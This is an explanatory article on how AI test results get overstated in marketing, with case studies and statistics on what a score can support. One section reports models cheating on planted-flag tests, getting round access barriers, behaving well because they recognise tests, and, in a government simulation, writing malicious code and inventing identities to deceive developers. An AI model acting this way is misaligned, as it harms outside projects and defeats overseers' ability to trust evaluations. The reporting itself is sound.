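# Limiting what an AI evaluation result may be advertised to show

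## What is an evaluation claim?

An evaluation claim is a public statement about an AI system that rests, explicitly or implicitly, on a test result. "Our model answers 94% of graduate-level science questions correctly" is an evaluation claim. So is "our safest model yet", if readers will assume that somebody measured safety. Developers make such claims in launch posts, technical reports, sales presentations, interviews and documents for investors. These claims are advertising in the broad sense, since they help to sell a product or reassure the people it will affect.

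A test result holds for a particular version of a system, on particular tasks, at a particular date. Public statements tend to omit these conditions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI testing practice, describes test results as an important marketing tool and warns that they circulate far beyond the conditions that produced them. Medicine has faced a similar problem for longer. In the United States, a drug company may generally promote a drug only for its indication, meaning the condition and patients for which the regulator approved it. AI companies usually have no such list of approved uses to limit their marketing.

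### Tests, benchmarks and scores

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The evaluator is whoever runs the test, which may be the developer, a hired company, a non-profit or a government institute. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems face the same questions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides a benchmark into a dataset of inputs, usually with the desired outputs, and a metric, the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. That number is the score, so if the metric is the share of correct answers, a model that gets 470 of 500 mathematics problems right scores 94%.

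The score also depends on the test setup: the prompts, tools, computing budget and surrounding software with which the evaluator runs the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the work of institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators record how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers, how much effort it could spend on reasoning, how they combined several attempts at one question, and whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also record which company's servers ran the model, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Evaluators should keep full logs of what went into the model and what came out, along with the version and settings, because the logs may be useless to later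 readers without them.

The same guide has evaluators define the exact ability they want to measure before they start, partly because a precise definition limits the claims that anyone can make from the result. A test of whether a model can answer graduate-level science questions supports claims about answering such questions, but not the claim that the model is a scientist.

Even a statement that looks exact can be vague about which test it means. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, trace the sentence "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of that benchmark, within a collection of results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Public reports usually give only the model, a benchmark name and a score.

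### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability tests measure what a system can do. Safeguard tests measure whether the developer's protections hold, for instance whether the model refuses to help with a crime and whether a determined user can get round the refusal. Propensity tests measure propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines as what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured traits such as risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, and found that these traits made systems with similar capabilities perform differently, in predictable ways. Uplift studies compare people who have the AI system with people who have, say, only an internet search.

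These tests often need opposite setups. An evaluator measuring the most a model can do may switch off its safeguards, because a refusal would look like an inability, but one testing whether customers can misuse the product has to leave them on. The same model can therefore do something dangerous in one test and refuse to do it in the other, and both results are correct. A company can mislead readers by quoting either result as an answer to the other question.

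A success rate does not fully describe a system's reliability. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks through software tools) that succeeds 70% of the time. That figure does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks, which a customer could plan around, from one that fails on different tasks each time. It also counts an answer in the wrong format and a deleted database as one failure each.

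Some tests described as safety tests mostly measure ability. Eriksson and colleagues report that Ren and colleagues found that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks rise with general capability. A developer can then present a more capable model as a safer one, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

### From test log to sales slide

An evaluator's results usually reach the customer through a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks at release. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, counts system cards among the main public documents that developers of the most advanced models use to explain a release. They grew out of the model card, a 2018 proposal for documenting a single model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues for a wider document because much of the risk comes from the product around the model.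 The contents of system cards vary, however. The newsletter article *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that some organizations use the name for a document about an application's architecture, while others use it for one about a model family, its tests and the decision to release it.

An invented case shows how a result can change before it is advertised. A developer, Corvane, hires a testing firm, Pell, to find out whether its new model, Corvane 4, refuses to help with fraud.

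| Document | What it states | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Pell's test log | The build of 12 May refused 480 of 500 requests for help with fraud. All were in English, with one message and one attempt each. Corvane's input filter was on, and a second AI model graded the answers. With the filter off, the model refused 410. | Nothing |
| System card | "In an outside evaluation, Corvane 4 refused 96% of 500 English-language requests for help with fraud." | The build, the filter, the run without it, the single message and attempt, the grader |
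| Launch post | "Corvane 4 refuses 96% of harmful requests." | Fraud, English, the number of requests, the outside evaluator |
| Sales slide | "96% safe. Independently verified." | Refusal, which is the only thing that Pell measured |

Nobody needs to have lied for this to happen. Each writer shortened a sentence that a colleague had already approved, and whoever made the slide may never have seen the log. The slide also adds the word "verified", which Pell never used. Suppose the customer is a Brazilian bank that will connect its own software to the model without Corvane's filter, and whose clients write in Portuguese. The nearest figure in the log is 82%, from the run without the filter, but that run used requests in English, and the figure was dropped at the first step.

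Real results are also often published without the conditions under which they were obtained. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in public reports and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with published results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none. Omitting one of these settings, such as the randomness of the model's answers, does not by itself mislead customers, but the figures suggest that much of the context is missing before anyone in marketing uses the result.

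### Six kinds of overreach

A claim can go beyond its result in six ways. The examples here are invented or simplified; companies have supplied plenty of real ones.

1. The claim covers another system or version. A company advertises its small, cheap model with the score of the large one from the same family.
2. The claim covers other tasks or users. A model passes the bar exam, and the advertisement offers it for legal work. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Eriksson and colleagues quote on this, object that a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions all day. The same stretch happens with people: the review also reports that safety tests deal almost exclusively with English, while the customers may speak anything.
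3. The claim assumes another test setup. A coding model solves 80% of problems when it gets ten attempts at each and the evaluator counts the best, but the customer's tool makes one attempt. This error can also run in the reassuring direction. "Our model cannot help with cyberattacks" may rest on a test with poor prompts, and the International Network warns that such tests underestimate what a model can do.
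4. The claim names a broader quality. "Safe" stands in for "refused these prompts".
5. The claim outlives its date. A refusal rate stays on the company's website for a year, during which users have found new ways round the safeguards.
6. The claim borrows an endorsement that the evaluator never gave. A government institute tests a model before release, and the press release describes the model as "cleared" by the government.

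Most of these overreaches are easy to fix. The writer can add the version, the language or the date, or remove the institute's name. A claim about a broader quality is harder to fix, because no amount of detail about 500 fraud requests can establish safety in general. Overreaches can also combine. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that getting from a benchmark result to a consequential claim usually takes more than one step, and gives an example from legal research in which a benchmark and a study of real use could each be sound without connecting to each other.

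### Express and implied claims

The express claim on Corvane's slide is its literal wording, "96% safe, independently verified." Its implied claims are whatever else a reasonable reader takes from it. A bank would probably infer that the figure applies to the product on offer and that the outside firm looked at safety as a whole.

American advertising law treats both kinds as claims. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, judges a whole advertisement by its net impression on the people it targets. Accurate text further down, or in fine print, may not correct a false headline, because many readers only glance at the headline. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The agency judges an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know, so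 the same slide might mislead a bank's branch managers but not its security engineers. The FTC (1984) later confirmed that sellers need support for objective claims of both kinds before they publish them.

### Who relies on these claims, and why they cannot check

Consumers mostly see the slogan, but businesses also use evaluation reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards institute, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of these reports. Investors treat scores as signs of who is ahead, and Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as part of how companies attract investors. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, which gives developers a reason to understate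 results as well as to inflate them.

Hardly any of these readers can repeat the test, because they would need the same version of the model, the settings, the questions and the grading method. Evaluators often keep the questions private because a model that has seen them in training will score too high, but this also prevents customers from repeating the test. Customers can rarely compare the result with another organization's, either. In the records of Reuel and colleagues, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences come from chance or setup, but a customer who sees only one score cannot tell that the scores differ.

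Buyers can judge a product's everyday usefulness by trying it, but a trial can easily miss rare failures. If an agent does something destructive once in a thousand uses, a trial of 200 uses has about a four in five chance of showing nothing wrong. The FTC said in 1983 that sellers have little incentive to mislead buyers about a cheap product that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves. A chatbot that drafts emails fits that description fairly well. But buyers can't easily check a claim that a model will resist fraudsters or can run a company's accounts unsupervised, so market pressure will do much less to deter sellers from making misleading claims of that kind.

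Two questions remain. The first is what a given result supports, which is a matter of measurement that people who understand the test can often settle. The second is who should stop a seller from claiming more than that. Candidates include the evaluator (through its contract with the developer), a regulator who reads the claim before publication, and a court that hears about it afterwards. People might agree that 480 refusals do not make Corvane 4 "96% safe" and still disagree about whether a regulator should have reviewed the slide before the bank saw it.

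## How have AI test results been overstated in marketing?

Regulators have acted on accuracy claims by a few smaller sellers, including Workado, IntelliVision and Pieces Technologies. Overstatements by the big developers have more often come out because a benchmark's owner complained or somebody read the footnotes. Hardly any of the advertised scores in these cases were invented, but most came from a different version of the model or from a test much narrower than the advertisement suggested.

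### Another version: Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Ahmed Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, announced it in a post that the programmer Simon Willison preserved. In one sentence, he promised a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". Visitors to LMArena compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings.

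Meta had not released the experimental version. Al-Dahle's sentence discloses this if read literally, but it pairs the price of one model with the score of another, and most readers would have taken the score as evidence about the Maverick they could download.

LMArena objected within days, writing in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a model customized to please human voters. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then changed its policies and tested the released model, which finished below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as AiNews reported. It ranked 32nd, according to a user's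 post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta replied that it had optimized the variant for conversation and that it often tries out several variants. It also denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores, as Forlini (2026) recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Its position weakened in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This claim goes further than LMArena's complaint, which concerned a single leaderboard. LeCun was leaving to found a startup and had many other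 criticisms of Meta, so his account should be treated with some caution, but LMArena had already documented one such swap.

### Another setup: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends partly on how many moves the player takes compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that owns the benchmark, runs every model in the same deliberately plain setup.

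In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the setup ARC Prize used to test models on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and, once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh at every move. When OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

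Whoever was right about the better setup, OpenAI reported this result well, because a customer could tell what each number meant. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states the cause of the gain in its title and gives both scores, the exact settings and the set of games. It also includes an estimate of 48% for the average human tester, which was higher than OpenAI's own best figure. The company had little to lose by being this open, since it was arguing that setups matter.

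Five weeks later OpenAI launched a new model and was less careful. The second paragraph of the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as "saturating" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, but the post mentions the change of settings only in a footnote. The results table omits Astra's score on the standard setup, which was 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores, with a full breakdown by reasoning effort, meaning how much thinking the model may do. The setup mattered more than reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, far above its best result on the standard one.

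OpenAI's table also puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although those two scores come from the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% the like-for-like comparison, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the unequal one without the caveat. The like-for-like improvement is still enormous, so the unequal comparison was rather unnecessary. OpenAI knew from its July experiment that Sol does much better with the two settings on. TNW adds that Opus 5 cleared every level using a setup Nvidia built.

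OpenAI has a reasonable defense of the 99.9% itself. Any developer can use the two settings, and people who work in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already have them. For these customers, the adapted score may well be more informative. ARC Prize accepts that it is legitimate to ask both how models compare under identical conditions and how well a model does with its maker's own tools, and it now publishes both scores with labels. The mistake was to compare the adapted score with scores measured under identical conditions.

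At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. TNW treats the benchmark score as the basis for the announcement, though OpenAI had other evidence of Astra's abilities. The benchmark consists of puzzle games with fixed rules, which are weak evidence of ability at most paid work. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

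The same gap between setups reappeared in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newer scores in this table.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | No score given |

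News coverage can leave out the conditions of a test even when the developer did not write the claim. Which model is best at ARC-AGI-3 depends on the setup, and Anthropic's model leads on the standard one. The press did not always mention that there were two setups. The Brazilian site TecStudio put the 100% score in the headline and summary of *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) without giving the setup. OpenAI may bear less of the blame this time, since ARC-AGI-3 is not among the charts from its launch post that Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

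### A launch post that kept changing

Forlini compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra post from its first day and found that OpenAI had changed several scores. Astra's rate of hallucinations (false statements the model makes up) on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Other edits favored Anthropic by raising its models' scores on a healthcare benchmark.

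OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version, setup and run, and that the edits were fixes to give its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to explain what had changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious and described "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns a test under different conditions to get a better number.

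A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave 99.9%. These scores match ARC Prize's results on the adapted setup at "max" and "high" reasoning effort. OpenAI discloses in small print that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning it ran several settings and quoted the best. The choice of effort changes the score by about three points at most on the adapted setup, but on the standard setup Astra's results ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. A customer who picked a cheaper setting could therefore have got much weaker performance than the headline score suggested.

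Nobody outside OpenAI could trace the hallucination figure in the same way. Reuel and Hardy found that the system card did not even give the number of test items. Reuel and colleagues found that such gaps are normal in public reports.

The post also has a case where the tested system differs from the product. OpenAI advertises a 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it ran the test without the product's safeguards. Further down, OpenAI says that the version on sale will refuse to create such attacks. A security team that bought Astra because of the 100% score would have been disappointed, although OpenAI had disclosed the reason.

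### When the other contestant is a doctor

The conditions under which people are tested also affect how they compare with an AI system. In June 2025, Microsoft announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that its diagnostic system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which it described as more than four times the rate of experienced physicians.

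The study behind the claim, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 published cases into exercises in which the system could ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain worked through some of the same cases and diagnosed an average of 20% correctly. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines and AI tools. The journal publishes these cases because they are hard, often even for specialists.

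David Sontag, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, told Wired that doctors do not normally work under such restrictions. Microsoft had disclosed the restrictions in its announcement, explaining that it wanted to compare the system with unaided human performance. It also said that the system needed more testing before clinical use. The study supports the claim that the system beat unaided generalists on difficult published cases. But a hurried reader would remember "four times better than doctors", which is a claim about ordinary medical practice, and the researchers did not test that.

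### A broader quality: "the world's most aligned model"

OpenAI opened its GPT-6 Astra post by calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". "Aligned" means roughly that the model does what its users and developer intend, including respecting unstated limits. The claim that Astra is the most intelligent seems inconsistent with the post's own results, which place it fourth of six models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind three of Anthropic's. The claim that it is the most aligned is harder to check, and more people might rely on it.

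The post's introduction relies mainly on one test. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in an incident involving ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must extract a hidden string, called a flag, from a target. Afterwards, OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and planted a second flag outside the target, in the equipment that runs the test. A model that goes after this flag is cheating. According to the post, GPT-5.6 Sol went outside its target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Sol's rate at 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort.

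OpenAI claims much less for the zero in the system card, where it explains that the test provides "limited evidence about other tasks" because it used two planted services during unusually difficult exercises. OpenAI expanded this explanation on 9 September, six days after the launch. Its other tests found a smaller improvement. In simulated office work with the default instructions, 3.0% of Astra's runs ended in an unintended outcome such as a data leak, against 8.0% for Sol. When the models ran into a warning or an access barrier, Astra tried to get round it 19% of the time and Sol 64%. These figures are more useful than the zero to a company deciding how closely to supervise Astra.

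These results don't compare Astra with the rest of the world's models. Only one of the six rows in the post's table of alignment results includes another company's models. In that row, which reports a test OpenAI made itself, Astra had 2.4% bad outcomes, against 9.5% for the best Anthropic model. Later in the post, OpenAI makes a claim that fits this evidence, that Astra causes fewer misaligned outcomes than the other frontier models it tested. Anthropic also limited its comparison when it advertised Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its "most aligned model yet", a phrase quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, since it was comparing the model only with its own earlier ones.

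Critics also doubted that the tests measured alignment at all, since a model that recognizes a test may behave well because it is being tested. The critique *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its runs on the planted-flag test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, found that Astra often noticed Apollo's tests too. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior therefore "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment either way, as quoted in the newsletter Transformer. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, suspected that OpenAI had fixed the specific behaviors without fixing their cause.

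The most direct counter-evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In its simulation of the summer's incidents, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside software project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. The rate of this behavior reached 12% when the instructions didn't make clear whether the model was allowed to use the internet. The institute noted that Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might have behaved differently in a real one. The same caveat would also apply to the result of zero.

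OpenAI put its expanded caveats in the system card, but a revised version of the launch post, with several scores changed since the first day, still began with the "most intelligent and aligned" claim. The UK results, available at launch, are hard to reconcile with that claim. "Better behaved than our previous model in our tests" would have been defensible, with a note about test awareness.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

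LexisNexis advertised its legal research assistant, Lexis+ AI, with the promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In a 2024 study titled *Hallucination-Free?*, researchers at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 legal questions to it and to competing products. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. By that measure, the legal tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

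LexisNexis replied that it had promised real, working citations but never perfect answers. Its wording allows that reading, but many customers would have taken "hallucination-free" to also rule out citations to real cases that do not support the point, which are of little use to a lawyer.

Thomson Reuters, a competitor, had a better complaint, which was that the first version of the study had tested its Practical Law assistant instead of its Westlaw research tool. But the company had not let the researchers use the Westlaw tool. It then gave them access, and in the retest the tool had the highest error rate of the legal products, around a third. The company answered that its internal testing had found about 90% accuracy. The two tests used different questions and different definitions of an error, so comparing their results can't settle the dispute.

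### Borrowed names: HireVue and Clearview

In January 2021, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that an outside audit had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditor was the firm of Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of unfair algorithms, and her involvement made the statement more credible. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected that it covered only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The audit had not examined the facial analysis for which critics had attacked HireVue, and which the company said it had dropped. HireVue let the public download the report only on terms that restricted sharing it, which made the announcement harder for others to check.

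Clearview AI sells police a tool that matches a photograph against billions of images from the web. In marketing material from 2019, the company reported 100% accuracy in a test of 834 American politicians. It said that the test followed the method of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had not tested Clearview.

The ACLU called Clearview's report "absurd on many levels". In its own 2018 test, the ACLU had used Amazon's face-recognition product to search for members of Congress in a collection of arrest photographs. Every match was therefore a mistake, and it found 28. Clearview searched for politicians in a database bound to contain many pictures of them. Its test showed that the tool could find famous people in clear photographs. Police also need to know how often it will name the wrong person when the right one is missing from the database, or when the picture is a blurry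 still from a shop camera.

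## How much can a test result support?

A police force that buys Clearview's tool because of its 100% score has to assume many things the test did not cover, including that officers will treat the matches with care.

Educational psychologists have long worried about this problem because schools and employers draw large conclusions from small exams. Many hold an argument-based view, in which validity is a property of a particular interpretation of a score, not of the test alone. For example, an arithmetic exam can be good evidence that a pupil can do long division but poor evidence that she would make a good engineer.

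Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this view to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. In their scheme, a measurement M supports an inference I only when combined with assumptions A (M ∧ A → I). Larger conclusions need more assumptions. They recommend four steps: state the intended conclusion exactly, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. OpenAI took the last step in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which stated limits on what the planted-flag result could show, but not in the launch post.

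### A chain of evidence

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together enough to justify even the shortest inference, from the questions in a test to more questions of the same kind. The questions must be independent of the model, which rules out questions it saw in training; they must be independent draws from one population; and there must be enough of them. A score that meets these conditions is a fair estimate of how the model would do on further questions from that population, but it carries no information about other tasks. To claim general progress in image recognition from results on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, researchers also need evidence that the progress carries over to other collections.

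Reynolds adds that several studies can each be sound and still fail to connect. He proposes a "projectibility audit". The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked when people may project a pattern from cases they have seen onto cases they have not. An auditor describes the start and end of each inference in five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Wherever the end of one inference differs from the start of the next, whoever makes the claim must provide evidence to bridge the gap.

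Two accurate test results can make an unsafe product seem safe. In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and in another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. But the tool might miss a controlling case on 20% of requests, and if the lawyers didn't run their own searches, a fifth of the final memos would be defective. Neither figure would reflect these defects, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers' study counted only invented citations.

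Reynolds also works through a longer case with made-up results. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for its model, and an employment-law group in Ontario considers a product built on that model. The firm would use it to draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. It tests the product on 200 past requests of each type and has lawyers review every draft. It also repeats the test with irrelevant cases planted near the top of the search results. The firm will accept the product for a type of request only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the reviewed memos are defective and no untraceable citation survives review.

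| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on the final rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases planted | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
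| Notice period, irrelevant cases planted | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

An advertisement for "employment law research" would cover all four rows, although the evidence supports only one. The firm's good result on termination clauses also does not confirm the developer's benchmark score. The firm tested only one product, so it cannot know whether systems with higher scores write better memos. It does not need the score for this decision because it has its own test result. If the developer advertised the firm as proof of its model's legal reasoning, it would be claiming support that the study did not provide.

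Few buyers will grade 800 drafts twice, and Reynolds accepts that narrower claims can be supported with less evidence. But a developer that wants to advertise performance in a profession should expect to need evidence of this kind.

### Zero harmful answers in 600 prompts

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer, pays the testing firm Pell to put 600 health questions to its model, Corvane 4, and Pell finds no harmful answers. Corvane's marketing staff wants to write "zero harmful answers".

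If the model's true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of 600 harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^600. At a rate of 0.5%, this chance is about 5%, so Pell can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.5%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound after n trials without a failure at roughly 3/n, which here is 3/600.

Over 10 million similar conversations, a bound of 0.5% allows up to 50,000 harmful answers. The real number might be zero, but the test can't reliably distinguish zero from thousands. If the true rate were 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful answers, Pell would still get a perfect result 55% of the time. To lower the bound to 100 harmful answers in 10 million, Pell would need about 300,000 prompts without a failure.

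The calculation also assumes that the 600 prompts are independent. If Pell produced them by changing the names and ages in 20 basic questions, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, Pell has only 20 independent observations and the bound is about 14%. Even with 600 independent prompts, a grader that misses half of the harmful answers doubles the bound to 1%.

Selective publication can do more damage than either. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a one in six chance of passing the test without a failure. If Corvane runs the test five times with fresh prompts, there is a 59% chance that at least one run will be perfect, and Corvane could advertise only that run.

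The most important assumption is that the prompts resemble real use. Pell's staff may write tidy questions in one message, while real patients leave out the drug they are taking and mention it ten messages later. The bound does not apply to those conversations, and testing another 10,000 tidy questions would not change that. If Pell instead deliberately chose hard questions, everyday use is probably safer than the bound suggests. In both cases, the 0.5% figure describes Pell's questions, and somebody has to show that customers' questions are similar before applying it to them.

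### 82% against 80%

Corvane also wants to advertise that its model "outperforms" a rival, because its model scored 82% on a benchmark and the rival scored 80%. Each system answered its own independent sample of 500 questions. The standard error of the gap, or the typical size of its chance variation, is √(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.80 × 0.20/500), about 2.5 percentage points. The 2-point gap is only 0.8 standard errors. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −3 to +7 points, so the rival may well be the better system. Corvane would need to test each system on around 3,000 questions for a gap of this size to reach the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

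A paired comparison could still support the claim. If both systems answer the same 500 questions, the evaluator can ignore the ones that both got right or both got wrong and look only at those that one system got right and the other got wrong. Corvane 4 got 410 questions right and its rival got 400, so Corvane 4 must have gotten ten more of these right than its rival. But the total number of such questions can vary a lot with the same scores.

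| Only Corvane 4 was right | Only the rival was right | Chance of a split this uneven if the systems are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 4% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |
| 82 | 72 | 47% |

The advertised scores are the same in every row, 82% against 80%. The evidence for Corvane 4 is strong in the top row, but in the bottom row it is no stronger than it would be with separate samples. A customer who sees only the two scores can't tell which row applies.

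Even a clear win may hold only for the questions in the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the statistical guide NIST AI 800-3 in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger universe of similar questions. "Scored 82% on this benchmark" is a claim about benchmark accuracy, while "answers 82% of graduate-level science questions" is at least a claim about generalized accuracy.

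Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain because the model may answer the same question differently each time, and an evaluator can reduce that uncertainty by asking each question many times. Repetition does not remove the uncertainty about generalized accuracy, because a different set of questions might have been harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The standard errors calculated above for Corvane are for generalized accuracy.

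NIST illustrated its methods with 22 leading models and three common benchmarks. It favors a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. This often narrows the margin of error but requires more assumptions about the data. It also reveals differences that an average hides. For example, a group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. But they answered a given table question more consistently, so a customer could more easily learn which table questions to avoid.

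Claims to be "state of the art" usually rely on an average across many tasks, and averages bring further problems. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards for language, speech, image, video, tabular and forecasting models, using results available by the end of 2025. Oh took up to 20 top models from each leaderboard and compared every pair, 1,702 pairs in all. For the model with the better average, there were three checks:

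- Its average lead had to be more than a fifth as large as the variation in that lead from task to task.
- It had to win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its lead had to survive the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

The better model failed at least one check in just over half of all pairs. The failure rate ranged from 39% on a version of MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, to 75% on a forecasting leaderboard. It was 62% on another leaderboard that used the same forecasting models and data but a different error formula. On MMLU, the failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with 57. It was highest among the top ten models, whose developers are the most likely to advertise their rank.

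An average can still be correct when a result fails a check. A model can have the best average while losing on most tasks, and a buyer who wants a generalist might reasonably choose it. Oh accepts this and asks only that authors write something like "ranks first on this benchmark" and add the share of tasks won.

### When the test measures something else

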